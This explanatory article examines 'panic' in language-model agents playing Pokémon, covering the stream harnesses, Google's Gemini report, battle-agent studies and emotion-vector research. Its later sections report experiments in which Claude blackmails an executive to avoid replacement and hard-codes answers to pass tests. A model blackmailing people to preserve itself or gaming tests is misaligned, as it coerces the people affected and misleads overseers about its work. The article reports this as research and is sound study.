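# Panic and confusion in language models playing Pokémon on livestreams

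## The livestreams and how a language model plays Pokémon

In 2025 two software engineers each connected a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to a Pokémon game from the 1990s and let the public watch on the streaming site Twitch. David Hershey, who works at the AI company Anthropic, launched Claude Plays Pokémon in February, with the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red. Joel Zhang, an independent developer with no connection to Google, followed on 28 March with Gemini Plays Pokémon, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue. The two games are nearly identical, except that a few creatures appear in only one of them. The streams ran for hundreds of hours and showed the game beside the reasoning the model wrote before each move. Gemini finished Blue in May. Claude needed newer models and more than a year of attempts to finish Red, as *On getting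 unstuck* describes.

Hershey started the project as a hobby in June 2024. He was helping Anthropic's customers build agents, systems where a model picks an action, sees the result and continues toward a goal without a person steering it, and he wanted somewhere to experiment himself. In MLOps Community's *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025), a podcast interview from the first days of the stream, he said he chose Pokémon because it would be the most fun. Claude 3.0 Sonnet never left the house where the story begins, according to Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025). Claude 3.5 Sonnet left the house and wandered around, and an updated version in October 2024 got as far as its first Pokémon. Hershey considered making the project public then, but thought it would be a twelve-hour experiment at best. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2025, was the first version to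 make steady enough progress to be worth watching.

By then the hobby had also become a way to test language models. Most tests give the model a question and grade the answer. Ten hours of work is much harder to grade, but Hershey said in the interview that some of the grading is built into Pokémon, because after ten hours the model either has or hasn't beaten the next boss.

Zhang wrote on his project page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), that Claude's setup had many shortcomings and that he wanted to see how far Gemini could get with the right tools. He picked Pokémon Blue because Claude was already playing Red, and because Blue was the first Pokémon game he ever played.

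### The rules of the game

The player walks a character around a map of towns, roads and caves, catches creatures, and sends up to six of them into turn-based battles. Each Pokémon has hit points (HP) and faints when they reach zero. Each of its moves has power points (PP), and using the move uses up one. A visit to a Pokémon Center, the free hospital in most towns, restores both. Wild Pokémon attack in tall grass and in caves, so the party gradually loses HP and PP on a long walk underground, even if the player wins every fight. If the last Pokémon faints, the player blacks out, loses half their money and returns to a Pokémon Center.

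The player progresses through the story by beating the leaders of eight gyms, earning a badge from each. A player with all eight badges can enter Victory Road, a cave full of puzzles, and then fight the final battles to become Champion. The first three leaders are Brock, Misty and Lt. Surge. Mt. Moon, a cave with several floors, lies between Brock's town and Cerulean City, where Misty's gym is. After reaching Cerulean, the player must visit a character called Bill, who lives outside the city, before the story can continue.

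Other obstacles require hidden moves, special abilities that also work outside battle. CUT removes small trees, FLASH lights dark caves, SURF crosses water, STRENGTH pushes boulders, and FLY carries the player to any town they have already visited. Getting and using one takes several steps. The Gemini Team's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that, for FLASH, the model in Zhang's project had to catch ten Pokémon, walk back to find a researcher's aide who hands out the move, catch a Pikachu that could learn it, swap the Pikachu into the party through a computer, and teach it the move. A child with a guidebook can do this without much thought, but an agent has to keep track of the goal across many separate decisions, with battles and wrong turns in between.

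The move DIG and the item ESCAPE ROPE both take the player straight out of a cave or dungeon. This saves a weak party a dangerous walk, but the player loses any progress made toward the far exit.

### One step with Claude

A language model takes in text and images and produces text. It can't press buttons or watch the screen continuously, and it retains nothing from earlier calls except what its input repeats. Software called the harness shows the model the game, stores its records, and turns its answers into button presses. A step is one round of reasoning followed by one or more presses. Hershey and Zhang both usually call this an action.

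*Claude Plays Pokemon*, a blogger's technical write-up of the first stream, gives the most detailed account of Hershey's harness as it stood in early 2025. At each step, the software first assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, a description of the available tools, Claude's notes, and the recent history of moves and results. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the standing instructions, but the company described them as mostly tips on using the tools, plus a few reminders, such as not to trust what Claude already "knows" about the game.

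Claude then writes its reasoning, usually a paragraph, and calls a tool. In a typical case from Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, Claude noted that it had run into a wild Zubat, a bat, on its way to a certain square, recalled its strategy of fleeing such fights to save resources, and pressed one button. The harness passed the press to an emulator, a program that imitates the old Game Boy console, and sent back a new screenshot.

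Along with the screenshot, the harness sent Claude text read directly from the game's memory. The text listed the character's location and coordinates, money, badges and items, and each Pokémon's level, remaining HP and the PP left on each move. An overlay on the screenshot marked which squares the character could walk on. Hershey added this help because Claude had trouble reading the screen. Futurism's *Gotta Botch It All* quotes him saying Claude was "not particularly good at understanding what's on the screen at all." Claude also saw nothing between screenshots. If it pressed "up" five times and the character bumped into a tree after the first press, it saw only the final picture.

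Claude had three tools. The first pressed buttons, singly or in a sequence. The second was a navigator. Claude named a square visible on the current screen, and ordinary path-finding code found the shortest route and moved the character there, or returned an error if no route existed. Hershey told MLOps Community that the navigator was the only real simplification he made, and that he added it because the model was bad at judging its position relative to its destination. The third tool edited the notes.

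Claude needed the notes because a model's context window, the amount of text and images it can take into account at once, is limited. Claude's held 200,000 tokens, which are pieces of words, and a playthrough quickly exceeds that. About three days into the stream, Claude had taken 16,884 actions, each with its own screenshot. The harness therefore kept clearing the history, in a process Hershey compared to an accordion. About every 30 actions, Claude wrote a summary of recent events, and the harness deleted the full record and put the summary at the start of the next stretch.

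Summaries of that kind get too long if the model tries to keep everything, and they lose information if it doesn't. The notes were meant for information that had to be kept. They stayed in the prompt permanently, in four sections for current status, progress, objectives and inventory. Claude alone decided what to add, change or delete, so its long-term memory included its own mistakes. In one entry that the blogger reproduced, Claude recorded that it was at the door of Cerulean's Pokémon Center, with coordinates and a description of the blue roof, when it was actually in front of a random house. In this case the mistake became clear a few steps later, when the door didn't lead where Claude expected.

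After each summary, another language model, the critic, reviewed the notes for contradictions, outdated entries and gaps. Claude received the critic's comments and could act on them or ignore them.

Hershey had built a more elaborate setup than this, then removed much of it. He told the podcast that each new Claude model let him delete instructions he had written to stop an older model's blunders, and that the new model played better without them. But he kept the setup simple mainly because he wanted to see what a model could work out in a game with as little preparation as possible. Engadget reports him explaining that programming a route through the game would only have tested whether Claude follows instructions, which everyone at Anthropic already knew it did well. This makes the stream slow and often painful to watch, but it also means that Hershey makes fewer of the decisions viewers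 see.

### One step with Gemini

Zhang's loop is broadly similar. His program takes a screenshot, lays a grid over it, reads data from the game's memory, and sends everything to Gemini. Gemini answers with button presses or calls a helper. The program presses the buttons, waits for the game to respond, and starts again.

The two agents differed in how much of the game they received as text. Gemini 2.5 Pro could make little sense of the raw pixels of a Game Boy screen, so Zhang translated the information it needed into words and coordinates. For one stretch of the game he removed the images altogether, and according to *Gemini 2.5* the model played about as well without them. When Claude walks into a wall, it is always possible that it misread the screen, but this is a much weaker explanation for Gemini, which was given the locations of walls as text.

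The most important part of that text was a map. Whenever Gemini explored a square, the harness permanently recorded its type (water, grass, a tree that CUT can remove), a count of visits, and any door or staircase leading elsewhere. Unexplored squares stayed hidden, and Zhang gave Gemini standing instructions to explore. Some viewers called the map cheating. Zhang replied that people build such maps in their heads as they play and that language models could not yet do so on their own. That seems fair, though the map means that his stream tested something different from Hershey's.

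Gemini also kept a list of primary, secondary and tertiary goals, with further entries for contingency plans, preparation, exploration and team composition. It could rewrite the list at any time. At least through the first half of June 2025, it had no free-form notes like Claude's, though Zhang's page listed them as a possible future feature.

Every 100 turns, the harness had Gemini summarize its recent moves, then cleared them from the context window. Every 1,000 turns, Gemini compressed the accumulated summaries again. A conversation with a guard, for example, would be there word for word at first, then become a line in a summary, and after the next compression perhaps half a line, if Gemini kept it at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro can accept more than a million tokens, five times Claude's limit, so the summaries were partly a matter of cost. Zhang says their purpose was to save input tokens.

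Every 25 turns, a second instance of the same model acted as a critic, which Zhang named Guidance Gemini, or GG. It was prompted to review the player's last 100 actions and point out errors, including false statements about the game. GG also wrote a "walkthrough" suggesting what to do next. Zhang had considered giving it a guidebook but decided against it, so the advice came from what the model had learned about Pokémon in training. *Gemini Plays Pokemon* warns that this advice "can often be incorrect or incomplete."

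Finally, Gemini had two helpers for spatial problems. The pathfinder was another copy of Gemini that received the map and a destination and worked out a route. It could use breadth-first search, which lists every square reachable in one move, then every square reachable in two, and so on until it reaches the destination. The model did this in its written reasoning, without running code. It often used more than 100,000 tokens and found paths of up to 50 actions, or 150 in extreme cases. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed at much simpler routes, so the tool's performance depended on the model running it. The boulder strategist worked in the same way on the sliding-boulder puzzles of Victory Road. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of the prompts for both helpers.

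People disagree about whether Claude or Gemini had the better navigation tool. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, an essay from April 2025, leans toward Claude's, because ordinary code makes no mistakes about the route. A reader replied that Claude could only name squares on the current screen, so it still had to work out how to get around a long wall, while Gemini's pathfinder could find a route across half a map if Gemini had already explored it. The reader's argument is stronger, and I think most people who have watched Claude in a maze would agree.

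 A navigator that stops at the edge of the screen leaves the hard part of a maze to the model.

A harness can also create new problems. On the Cycling Road, a slope that pushes the character steadily south, Gemini once rolled into a spot with obstacles on every side but the north. A person could get out by tapping the buttons quickly, but Gemini could not because Zhang's harness put a delay between presses. Walking, DIG and ESCAPE ROPE all failed, and after four hours Gemini thought of using FLY. *Gemini 2.5* considers this impressive reasoning, since no ordinary player could have been trapped there and written about it.

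### The first results

Anthropic's announcement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet included a chart from a pre-release run in which the model won three badges. Futurism quotes the company's post about that run, which said the model beat Brock within hours and Misty days later. The three badges took about 35,000 actions, which *Claude Plays Pokemon* converts to roughly 140 hours, compared with 26 hours for an average person to finish the entire game. The gap is enormous, even though the human figure is probably too low, since such averages tend to come from enthusiasts who log their time after finishing a game.

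The public runs went less well. Writers number them differently, apparently because some count an early test. In the first run, not counting the test, Claude earned two badges and ended in Cerulean City, where it never worked out that it had to visit Bill. In the second, Claude deliberately let all its Pokémon faint to get out of Mt. Moon. Engadget calls that one the third run, and *Claude Plays Pokemon* labels the two runs second and third.

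Gemini's first run ended on 2 May 2025, when it became Champion after 813 hours. Zhang kept rebuilding the harness throughout the run. He added the pathfinder on 14 April, and Gemini then solved a maze that had held it up in the Rocket Hideout, a criminal gang's base. He added the boulder strategist later, after Gemini had solved two of Victory Road's four puzzles without it and slowed down on the third. Zhang maintains that he never gave specific hints, except when he told Gemini to speak twice to a certain gang member to get a key, because of a bug in the original game. According to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, however, he also tried telling Gemini directly to stay on one floor of the Hideout and solve its maze, but Gemini left the floor anyway.

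Zhang kept the harness fixed for the second run. He started the run on 17 May and restarted it on 22 May so that viewers could watch Gemini alongside a new Claude model starting from the same point. He promised not to intervene unless a limitation of the system left Gemini hopelessly stuck, in which case he would fix the problem and start over. Gemini finished in 406.5 hours, almost exactly half the time of the first run, even though it went through the Seafoam Islands, a hard, optional dungeon it had skipped before. In the Safari Zone, a park where the player pays to enter and has only 500 steps to find two hidden moves, it needed 5 attempts instead of 17.

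The improvement may not be due entirely to the finished harness, because Zhang had also switched to a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and added an instruction to play as a complete newcomer and disregard prior knowledge of the game. One run of each setup can't show how much each change contributed, or how much was luck.

Comparing Gemini with Claude is harder still. In mid-April Gemini had got nearly twice as far through the game on about 68,000 actions, while the Claude run then in progress had used about 215,000. Zhang asked viewers not to treat the streams as a benchmark because the two models received information so differently. Tests that gave the models less help support his warning. *Research Notes*, published anonymously, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on a basic harness that Hershey had published, and models from all three companies had trouble getting out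 of the bedroom where the game begins. The April essay estimates that a proper comparison would take at least ten full playthroughs for each model and perhaps a year of running time, by which point the companies would have replaced the models.

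## What Google reported as "agent panic"

Google's technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models came out in June 2025, a few weeks after Gemini first became Champion. The main text mostly covers Gemini's successes on the Pokémon stream, with long routes and hard puzzles. An appendix says more about its failures, chiefly false beliefs about the game and trouble with mazes, and includes one paragraph headed "Agent Panic", which the press reported on.

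### The paragraph in the appendix

*Gemini 2.5* reports that the model got into various situations that caused it to simulate "panic", such as when its party was running low on HP or PP. Gemini's visible reasoning then repeatedly mentioned the need to heal immediately or escape the dungeon, for instance with DIG or an ESCAPE ROPE. The paper calls this use of DIG and ESCAPE ROPE famous, presumably among regular viewers.

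Healing a weak party is good play, and often so is leaving the cave. But the team found it interesting that the rest of Gemini's reasoning seemed to get worse while the condition lasted. As an example, they report that Gemini completely forgot to use its pathfinder for whole stretches. They add that the behavior occurred often enough for people in the Twitch chat to notice it as it happened.

Gemini could forget to use the pathfinder because the harness never required it. Zhang explains on *Gemini Plays Pokemon* that the model picked its own destinations and either plotted a route or called the tool. Gemini was already in the Rocket Hideout when it got the tool, so it can't have forgotten it in Mt. Moon on the first run. The team refers to "the playthrough" without saying which of the two runs they mean.

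The paragraph includes no count of the episodes, no estimate of their length, and no sample of the reasoning. A bigger gap is the lack of any comparison with calm stretches. Gemini may also have neglected the pathfinder when its party was healthy, and nobody would have called that panic. To show that low health made a difference, the team would have needed to know how often Gemini used the tool the rest of the time.

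The team also did not test whether low health caused Gemini to play worse. Low health may have filled Gemini's reasoning with talk of danger and crowded out everything else, which is how most people read the paragraph. Big dungeons could also explain both problems, because they wear parties down and are hard to navigate at any level of health. The same appendix says Gemini repeatedly struggled with mazes where the goal looks close but the only way to reach it is a long detour. Bad navigation could even cause the low health, because Gemini would walk further and meet more wild Pokémon, which would weaken its party.

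Anyone with complete logs of what the harness sent Gemini could compare how often Gemini called the pathfinder at different levels of party health. A better test would use the emulator to make two copies of the same moment in a cave, one with a healthy party and one with a weak party, and let Gemini play on from each a few dozen times. If Gemini abandoned the pathfinder much more often with the weak party, the cave's difficulty couldn't explain the difference.

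The Twitch chat is decent evidence that the episodes happened, but it doesn't show how common they were. The two runs lasted more than 1,200 hours together, and people who watch that much learn to recognize patterns. But once they have recognized one, they tend to remember the dramatic cases and overlook the times when Gemini walked out of a cave at low health without incident.

### Why a weak party needs the pathfinder most

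An example with illustrative numbers, not taken from the streams, shows how much forgetting the pathfinder can set Gemini back. Suppose each tile of a cave carries a 4% chance of a wild encounter, and the exit is 50 tiles away along a route the pathfinder can plan. Gemini would have an average of 50 × 0.04 = 2 encounters on that route, and its chance of having none would be 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13%.

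Suppose Gemini wanders for 200 tiles without the pathfinder before it reaches the same exit. It would have 8 encounters on average, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 3,500.

A healthy party that can get through 20 more fights will almost always survive either walk, and loses only time and some HP if it wanders. A party that can survive two more fights but will black out in the third gets out about 68% of the time on the planned route and about 1% of the time if it wanders.

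The real game is easier than this because the player can try to run from wild Pokémon. Gemini can also skip the walk by using DIG or an ESCAPE ROPE, if it has one, or by blacking out on purpose. But if it does walk, going without a plan is riskiest when its party is weak.

This is another reason to compare these episodes with calm stretches. If Gemini forgot the pathfinder equally often at every level of health, viewers would barely notice when the party was strong, because Gemini would wander for a while and eventually find the exit. When the party was weak, the same lapse would often end in a blackout, which viewers would remember. Gemini could therefore seem to reason worse under pressure even if only the consequences of its mistakes changed.

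There could also be a real feedback loop. Each extra fight lowers the party's HP, and the harness passes the new figures to Gemini, which may make a model already focused on healing focus on it more. If it stops using the pathfinder as a result, it walks further and gets into more fights. The team's description fits this well, but it would also fit the more mundane explanation.

### How the press retold it

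Google's team writes that certain situations "cause" the model to simulate panic. This is easy to accept, since a model that reads that its party is nearly dead will naturally write about healing. The team words its second, more interesting claim more carefully, writing that this panic "appears to correlate" with worse reasoning.

Much of that care was lost when others retold the story. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025), a blog post from 17 June, says that stressful situations caused Gemini to "hyper-focus" on the stressful problem, which made it play worse. Google's paragraph makes no claim about focus. The explanation is a reasonable guess about the mechanism, but a reader of the post would take it for a finding.

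PC Gamer's headline, which begins *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon*, describes Gemini as repeatedly "panicking", in quotation marks. The article quotes Google's sentence about the correlation, then blames the first run's 813 hours on panic and on Gemini's search for an item that doesn't exist in Pokémon Blue. Google doesn't make that connection. The second run was much faster, but the harness and the model had changed between runs, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of panic. Panic may have slowed Gemini down, but nobody has published an estimate of how much.

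NDTV, an Indian news outlet, put "panics" in its headline as fact. Both articles say further down that AI systems don't feel emotions, and PC Gamer complains that Google chose the term to make the AI seem human. The complaint is fair, though PC Gamer's own headline weakens it. Researchers can study the behavior without settling whether "panic" describes the model's inner state.

### Panic switching in 2024

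Hu, Huang and Liu (2024) had already measured something similar in *POKÉLLMON*. They reported that a language model facing a strong opponent would sometimes switch Pokémon turn after turn instead of attacking, and they called this panic switching. Their agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and only fought battles, so it never had to find its way through a cave. The battles took place on Pokémon Showdown, an online simulator where each side has six Pokémon and fields one at a time.

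Switching takes up the player's turn. If the opponent attacks, the incoming Pokémon takes the hit and can't attack until the next turn. This can be worth it if the incoming Pokémon resists the attack, but repeated switches give the opponent free turns. In one battle the researchers describe, the agent switched three times in a row. The opponent used those turns to raise its attack to four times its normal strength, then quickly knocked out the agent's whole team.

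To measure the problem, Hu and colleagues had the agent play a rule-based bot that human players beat about 60% of the time. At each turn the agent received a text description of the battle and chose one of up to four moves or five switches. With only that description, GPT-4 won 26% of its battles. Feedback on the results of its earlier moves raised this to 36%, and notes on the strengths and weaknesses of each Pokémon and the effects of its moves raised it to 58%.

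The researchers then tested four versions of this improved agent that differed only in how they chose an action. The plain version just named one. The chain-of-thought version wrote an analysis of the battle before naming an action. The voting version generated an action three times independently, and the program took the most common answer. The last version proposed three actions and then chose the one it judged best. Each version played 100 battles.

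| How the agent chose | Battles won | Switch rate | Switches made right after another switch | Switches with another in the previous two turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 58% | 17.05% | 6.21% | 22.98% |
| Step-by-step analysis | 54% | 26.15% | 10.77% | 34.23% |
| Vote over three answers | 64% | 16.00% | 1.99% | 19.86% |
| Best of three, judged by the model | 60% | 19.70% | 5.88% | 23.08% |

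The last two columns are shares of the switches the agent chose to make, excluding those the game forces when a Pokémon faints.

Writing an analysis first made the agent switch much more, and a larger share of its switches came back to back. Given the average length of a battle, the percentages imply roughly 20 back-to-back switches per hundred battles for the plain version, 55 for the step-by-step version, and 6 for the voting version. Even the step-by-step version therefore averaged only about one every two battles, but giving the opponent a few free turns can be enough to lose a battle.

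The win rates are much weaker evidence. The step-by-step version won four fewer battles than the plain one (the paper's text has six, but its figures give four), and a difference that small could easily be luck. Even the ten-point gap between the step-by-step and voting versions would turn up by chance about one time in seven if the two methods were equally good. The experiment shows that the way of choosing changed how the agent switched, but its effect on results is less clear.

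Hu and colleagues also read the analyses and found what they describe as panic feelings. In one, the agent wrote that the opposing Pokémon had boosted its attack and could knock out the agent's slower Pokémon in a single hit, so it had to switch. This is good reasoning on any one turn, but the opponent is still dangerous on the next turn, and the same reasoning then leads to another switch. The researchers compare this to people who overthink under stress until they can't act.

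This is better evidence than Google's because the researchers deliberately changed one thing and measured the result. Asking for a written analysis increased switching, but the experiment doesn't show that fear-like content in the analysis was responsible. An agent that writes at length about the matchup might notice more often that another Pokémon looks slightly better. The researchers could have separated these explanations by comparing switches against strong and weak opponents, but their figures cover all opponents together.

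Voting worked mainly by making the agent more consistent. The overall switch rate fell only from 17% to 16%, while the share of back-to-back switches fell by two thirds. A switch that the model would propose only one time in three usually loses the vote, while a well-justified one usually wins. But the researchers don't mention any written analysis before the three votes, so they seem to have improved the plain version rather than fixed the step-by-step one.

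This fix would be hard to apply to Gemini's movement around the map. An agent in battle has at most nine choices, so three answers will often agree, but when walking, Gemini sends a string of button presses, and three sensible answers might all differ. Voting on the simpler question of whether to call the pathfinder could work, though it would take about three times as much compute as asking once.

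The other half of the experiment would be easier to adapt to Gemini. *Gemini 2.5* describes a setting that caps how many tokens Gemini 2.5 Pro can use for reasoning before it acts. Someone could run the same low-health situation with a high cap and a low one to see whether more reasoning makes Gemini more or less likely to stop using the pathfinder. The pathfinder would need to keep its full token allowance.

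### Switching without panic

Judging by later battle agents, "panic" seems to be only one of several reasons to switch Pokémon too often. In *PokéChamp*, Karten, Nguyen and Jin (2025) built an agent that looks ahead. The language model proposes a few actions, predicts the opponent's replies, and scores the possible resulting positions. The program then picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, this agent beat the strongest rule-based bot in 84% of battles.

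The scoring instructions told the model to penalize excessive switching, but the agent still switched too much against stall teams, which rely on tough Pokémon that heal themselves while the opponent slowly wears down. In one battle, it had a Pokémon with a strong attack against the opponent's Blissey, which has very high HP, but it switched that Pokémon out and lost the replacement to traps on the field. It then brought the first Pokémon back, missed with the attack, and switched again.

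Karten and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty and short lookahead. The agent searches only a few turns ahead, which is too short to show the benefit of staying in and attacking until the stall team breaks. PokéLLMon also struggled against patient opponents, winning only 3 of its 16 battles against human players who used this kind of strategy. Hu and colleagues blamed the lack of a long-term plan. This could also explain some panic switching, since an agent without a plan for beating a strong opponent has little reason to stay in.

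In live demonstrations, people who knew they were facing PokéChamp found that it played badly against an opponent who switched Pokémon excessively, and they built a strategy around this weakness. In an example from the paper's appendix, the agent keeps using the same Fighting-type attack while the opponent alternates between two Pokémon that resist it. PokéChamp should have changed its move here but didn't, which is the opposite of PokéLLMon's tendency to change its decisions too easily. Karten and colleagues concluded that fair tests against people require the agent to be anonymous.

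Other models hardly switch at all. *PokéAI* (2025) compared several models in Pokémon Red battles. GPT-4o attacked aggressively and was reluctant to switch or run away, so it often lost HP faster. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to switch once, in the first round, to the Pokémon best suited to the opponent, and then kept it in. These battles differed from PokéLLMon's, so the comparison is loose, but clearly not every language model panic switches under pressure.

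These are mostly older models, and they were never the best at Pokémon battles. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 contest with more than 100 teams, in which programs trained specifically for Pokémon or built around search dominated the language models in battle.

Researchers disagree about what it means when a model switches often. *A Multi-Agent Pokemon Tournament for Evaluating Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models frequently withdrew Pokémon with low HP instead of sacrificing them, and interpreted this as careful planning, like a human player saving resources for the end of a battle. Some of those switches were probably good and some probably weren't, and the only way to tell is to compare each one with what would have happened if the Pokémon had stayed in.

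## What the word "panic" claims about a model

Google's team wrote that Gemini simulated "panic", which leaves open what the simulation consisted of. At least three explanations fit the fact that Gemini talked about healing and neglected its pathfinder.

### Three explanations for the same behavior

Gemini may have been imitating what a worried human player would write. A language model learns by predicting text, mostly written by humans, and some of that text describes players whose last Pokémon is about to faint. The imitation may have been limited to Gemini's commentary, in which case it would have neglected the pathfinder just as often if it had written calmly. Or the imitation may have extended to how Gemini played. Human players have no pathfinder to call, so a model that starts writing like a human player might also start navigating without the tool.

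Another possibility is that urgent text crowded out everything else. Gemini's recent history grew until the harness cleared it after 100 turns. If most of those turns are about healing, the description of the pathfinder is a small and distant part of the input. Any other topic repeated as often should then reduce pathfinder use just as much, even if the text is cheerful. Pathfinder use should also recover just after the harness clears the history, unless the urgency carries over into the summary. Zhang's logs could show whether it recovered.

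Google's *Gemini 2.5* reports in an appendix that the pathfinder could solve a Rocket Hideout maze in one attempt, while the main player struggled with mazes of that kind. This fits crowding well, because both were the same model but the pathfinder started with a clean context. The pathfinder also had a single job and could reason at length, so the clean context may not be the only reason it did better.

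The last explanation is that the model has an internal state that works like fear or desperation. Low health would activate this state, which would push the model toward the choices a frightened person would make. Strengthening the state should then change how the model plays even if every word in the context stays the same, and could do so while its written thoughts stay calm.

All three could be true at once. A model could acquire the state by learning to imitate frightened people. The state could then produce urgent sentences, which fill the context and trigger the state again on the next turn.

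### The "desperate" vector in Claude

The best evidence for an internal state comes from Claude, because nobody has published a similar study of Gemini. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters feeling that emotion, and they barred it from naming the emotion.

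A model turns each word or piece of a word into long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations over all the stories for one emotion, then subtracted the average over all the emotions. The result is a vector, a direction in the space of possible activations. The "desperate" vector represents what desperate stories have in common that other emotional stories lack. The researchers also removed the main patterns in neutral text to reduce interference from unrelated features.

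They then tested whether the vectors respond to meaning or just to emotional words. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more, in prompts that differ only in the dose. The "terrified" vector was more active at 8,000 mg, a dangerous dose, than at 1,000 mg. This is relevant to Pokémon because the harness also reports danger as a number.

Some vectors were also active during Claude's own work. The "desperate" vector rose during a coding session when Claude noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had tasks left. The "panicked" vector was active in training transcripts where an interface had frozen or the data contradicted the instructions. These situations resemble that of an agent stuck in a cave.

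To test whether the vectors affect behavior, Sofroniew and colleagues added them to Claude's activations while it worked, a method called steering. At a strength of 0.05, the added vector is 5% as long as the typical activations at that point in the network. In one test, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns that a company plans to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. At a strength of 0.05, steering toward "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering toward "calm" lowered it to zero.

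A second experiment is closer to a hard game. Claude had to write code that passed a set of tests, but no honest solution could pass them all. It could admit this or cheat, for example by hard-coding the expected answers. As the researchers raised the "desperate" steering from −0.1 to +0.1, the cheating rate rose from about 5% to about 70%. When they raised the "calm" steering over the same range, the rate fell from about 65% to about 10%.

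The task was identical each time, so emotion in Claude can't be only commentary. Crowding can't explain how the effect started. It may have contributed later, because a steered model writes different text and then reads it back.

On one of the coding tasks, Claude cheated in 30% of unsteered runs and in every run steered toward "desperate" at a strength of +0.05, yet the researchers saw no clear sign of desperation in the steered transcript they show. Steering away from "calm" produced just as much cheating, but Claude also wrote in capital letters and discussed whether it was supposed to "CHEAT". If Gemini has a similar state, people in the Twitch chat would have noticed only the episodes where it showed up in the text.

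Claude's cheating is weak evidence for explaining Gemini, because cheating isn't the same as reasoning badly. To cheat on that task, Claude had to notice that most of the test lists followed a regular pattern and that a formula could add them up. The closest result to a lapse in reasoning came from the "angry" vector. Blackmail peaked at a strength of about 0.025 and declined at higher strengths, because Claude told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. That is bad planning, but adding any large vector to a model might disrupt its planning.

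The vectors also follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words, unlike a mood, which lasts. The team searched for a lasting emotional state and found nothing convincing. Google describes a condition that persisted over stretches of play, so something would have to keep triggering it. The obvious candidates are the low HP figures that the harness sent every turn and Gemini's own urgent sentences, which it could reread. If the sentences matter, it is hard to separate crowding from the internal state, because deleting the text might end both.

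### Fear or a bad position

Steering shows that a direction inside the model affects its behavior, but Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that such directions may track situations rather than emotions. People use emotional language to describe having few options and little time, so a direction taken from emotional stories would also respond to those situations. The model would then be completing the pattern for an agent that is running out of options, without anything that works like desperation.

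Peiris cites Anthropic's safety report for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model trying to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rose while the model was making genuine attempts, fell when it settled on a trivial trick, and spiked when it doubted the trick would work. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as it presented a wrong proof. Peiris finds satisfaction with a wrong proof hard to reconcile with emotion, and thinks the vectors were tracking whether the model had a way forward. But people are also satisfied with wrong proofs if they believe them.

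It is harder to dismiss the same report's finding that positive emotion vectors made the model more likely to take destructive actions when it had the chance, while negative ones made it stop and think. A general rule that distress makes a model reckless can't explain both this finding and the cheating results. Gemini could in principle have become more careful when its Pokémon were low on health.

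Researchers could use Pokémon to distinguish between the two accounts by comparing a healthy party in a dead end with a nearly fainted party next to the exit. A vector that tracks a lack of options should be more active in the dead end, and one that tracks danger should be more active by the exit.

Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object on psychological grounds in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and the two psychologists consider these changes part of the fear itself. They accept that Claude's vectors alter its output, but see no sign that the vectors reorganize how it processes information. They add that a model can't narrow its attention because each pass through the network has a fixed structure. But a model's attention could narrow within that structure, because how much weight it gives to each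 earlier word depends on the text.

Anthropic's team didn't show that a fear-like state narrows a model's attention. But in Google's anecdote, the model forgot a useful tool while dwelling on a threat, which is roughly what narrowed attention would look like from outside. If that is what happened, crowding would be part of the fear-like state rather than a rival explanation.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that steering might work only because a model uses emotion concepts to predict text. It calls for evidence of a structure that follows the system's own history and circumstances and that human emotion concepts can't fully explain. That is a reasonable standard for saying an agent has emotions. Less evidence is needed to explain why the model forgot the pathfinder, because a concept that only helps predict text can still change which button the model presses.

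### Distressed output in Gemma and Gemini

Other researchers have measured how often models sound distressed, and Google's models do so unusually often. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models questions and impossible number puzzles, then repeatedly rejected their answers, often just by asking them to try again. Each of the nine produced 4,000 responses, which another model scored for distress from 0 (none) to 10 (complete breakdown).

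Gemma is Google's family of models with publicly available weights, the numbers that define a trained model. In conversations of eight turns, more than 70% of responses from Gemma's 27-billion-parameter version scored 5 or higher. Its average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Responses from Gemini models also showed unusual distress, though they never became incoherent as Gemma's did. Every model from other developers scored 5 or higher on less than 1% of responses. In Claude's worst responses, the signs of distress were little more than an "ugh" or a word in capitals.

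Much of the difference seems to come from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The team compared models before and after this stage by having them continue the opening of an answer. From a neutral opening, Gemma expressed strong distress in 2% of continuations before post-training and 6% after. Two other families, Qwen and OLMo, had similar tendencies to Gemma before post-training but showed no strong distress after it. Learning to imitate people may therefore make every model able to sound desperate, while post-training affects how often it does. A model from another developer might have written far less about danger in the same cave, but we couldn't infer from that whether it would have remembered the pathfinder.

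Soligo and colleagues also reduced the distress. Adding reassuring messages lowered Gemma's average score on three-turn puzzles from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of responses still scored 5 or higher. Training Gemma on 280 pairs of responses, each with one calm and one frustrated response, to prefer the calm one worked much better. It cut the share of responses scoring 5 or higher from 35% to 0.3%, with no loss on tests of mathematics and reasoning.

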